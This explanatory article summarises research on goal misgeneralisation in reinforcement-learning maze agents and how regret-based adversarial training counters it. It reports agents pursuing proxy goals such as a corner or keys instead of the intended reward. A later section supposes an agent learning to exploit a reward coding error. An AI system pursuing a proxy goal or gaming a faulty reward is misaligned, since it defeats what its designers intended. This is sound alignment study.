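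The other theorem concerns minimax regret. If a policy's largest regret is within $\epsilon$ of the smallest achievable, then

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda) - \epsilon$$

for every distribution $\Lambda$ of levels in the parameter space. The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole level. A single policy can then behave optimally on every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within $\epsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\epsilon$ on every level, and no change in how often levels occur can raise its average regret above $\epsilon$.

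Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved the converse, that any policy within $\epsilon$ of the best on every possible distribution must satisfy the minimax regret condition. If the adversary falls short of the maximum regret by $\delta$, the guarantee weakens to $\epsilon + \delta$. The guarantee can weaken further under partial observation, as in the T-mazes.

The two theorems differ less than they appear to. The first shows that a misgeneralising policy can appear nearly optimal, but not that training will find that policy. The second assumes that worst-case regret is near its minimum, which is much harder to achieve than low average regret. In effect, it shows that an agent with low regret everywhere cannot pursue the wrong goal. Experiments are needed to determine whether current methods can produce such an agent.

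### The three test environments

The experiments used grid mazes of 13 by 13 squares in which the agent sees the entire layout.

| Environment | Reward | Proxy | Usual training level | Distinguishing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reaching the cheese | reaching the top left corner | cheese in the corner | cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a dish | reaching the cheese | reaching the dish | cheese and dish together | cheese and dish apart |
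| Keys and chests | opening chests, which uses up keys | collecting keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In the third environment, an agent that has learned to value keys for their own sake does well when keys are scarce, but wastes time when they are plentiful because it collects more than it needs to open the chests.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels among the levels the random generator produced from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tried 0 and 100 per cent. They compared domain randomisation with robust replay and ACCEL. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could copy and vary distinguishing levels but couldn't turn an ordinary level into one.

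Both adversarial methods used two estimates of regret. One subtracts the agent's current average return from the highest return it has earned on the level. The other subtracts it from the best possible return, which a program can calculate exactly for these mazes. In the environment with keys, the program had to check 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests for every level.

To confirm that low scores came from the wrong goal and not from poor navigation, they measured three things, and a designer can do the same with any agent:

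| Return on ordinary levels | Return on distinguishing levels | Proxy achieved on distinguishing levels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | any | the agent pursues the true goal |
| high | low | often | goal misgeneralisation |
| high | low | seldom | the agent lacks the skill for these levels |
| low | low | seldom | the agent has not learned the task |

They also built 122 versions of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. These revealed blind spots, which were cheese positions the mouse failed to go to even though the same policy succeeded with many others. An average over random levels would have hidden these failures.

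### What the experiments found

Agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the proxy goal unless enough of their training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. The share needed was about 10 per cent in the cheese-in-the-corner and keys-and-chests environments, and about 1 per cent in the cheese-on-a-dish environment.

Adversarial training usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In the cheese-in-the-corner environment, every adversarial method learned the true goal when 1 per cent of the generator's levels were distinguishing, and some needed less. ACCEL with exact regret was the strongest combination, and it was robust in all three environments at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. The other adversarial methods all failed when the share fell below some threshold, and robust replay with estimated regret was the weakest of them.

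An agent pursuing the proxy has almost no regret on ordinary levels and high regret on distinguishing ones. In the two cheese environments, an agent under domain randomisation plays about 1.6 million levels in 200 million steps. If one level in 1,000 is distinguishing, it meets about 1,600 of them, and fewer than a quarter of its batches of 256 levels contain one, so they have a tiny effect on the average gradient. A regret adversary stores these levels when it finds them and replays them repeatedly, and ACCEL also adds edited copies to its buffer. Once the agent goes to the cheese wherever it is, regret on these levels falls and the adversary moves on to others.

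The measurements support this explanation. In almost every setting, the adversary chose distinguishing levels more often than the random generator produced them, and in most cases the increase was enough for the agent to learn the true goal.

The exception was keys and chests with estimated regret, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. An agent is unlikely to open all three chests quickly by luck when the maze contains only three, so the highest return it had earned was well below the best possible. The estimate therefore understated how useful the distinguishing levels were, and ACCEL made the problem worse by copying the wrong levels. ACCEL succeeded when it used exact regret.

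An adversary that minimises the agent's return did not help. In the corner environment, usually about 80 per cent of the mazes in its buffer had cheese the mouse couldn't reach, compared with 18 per cent of ordinary random levels. The resulting agents did poorly even on ordinary levels.

Adversarial runs in the cheese environments took about 80 minutes, twice as long as randomisation, so extra computation could explain the gains. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested longer training with cheese on a dish. When one level in 1,000 was distinguishing, agents trained with randomisation gradually learned the true goal after more than 200 million steps. When such levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of randomisation did not make agents as robust as most adversarial methods did in 200 million. This experiment had only three runs per method.

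The size of the effect depends partly on how the researchers set up the observations. In the dish environment, the agent's input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which makes the dish easier to learn. When both appeared once, all methods, including randomisation, were fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. The study therefore shows what adversarial training can do when a proxy is easy to learn, but not how often this happens in practice. It is also not fully independent, since Michael Dennis, who led the original work on PAIRED, co-wrote it.

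### Where the protection ends

The reward has to be correct even on rare levels, because a regret adversary measures regret against whatever reward the program contains. Suppose a coding error also rewards the mouse for touching a wall next to the cheese. On levels where touching the wall is quicker than reaching the cheese, a mouse that goes to the cheese has high regret under the faulty reward. The adversary would then choose those levels more often, and the mouse would learn to exploit the error. Such errors are most likely in unusual situations that the designer didn't think about, which are the same situations the adversary looks for.

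Other scores may not give the same protection as regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test learnability, but there is reason to doubt that it would work as well. A distinguishing level has a learnability of 0 if the mouse always runs to the corner and never reaches the cheese. Any protection would have to come from mazes where the mouse finds the cheese by accident on its way to the corner.

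The adversary also needs access to distinguishing levels. When the generator produced none and edits couldn't create them, adversarial training had none to amplify and the agents misgeneralised. When edits could move the cheese freely, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and the agents learned the true goal, even though the generator had produced none. A designer can often make these levels reachable without knowing the proxy in advance, by letting edits change every feature of a level independently.

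Testing for a wrong goal is harder than training against one in that the designer has to guess which proxy the policy may have learned. The designer can start by listing whatever accompanied the reward in nearly all training levels, such as a place, a colour or a nearby object, and then build test levels that separate each from the true goal. If the parameter space contains no such levels, the designer has to extend the simulator first.
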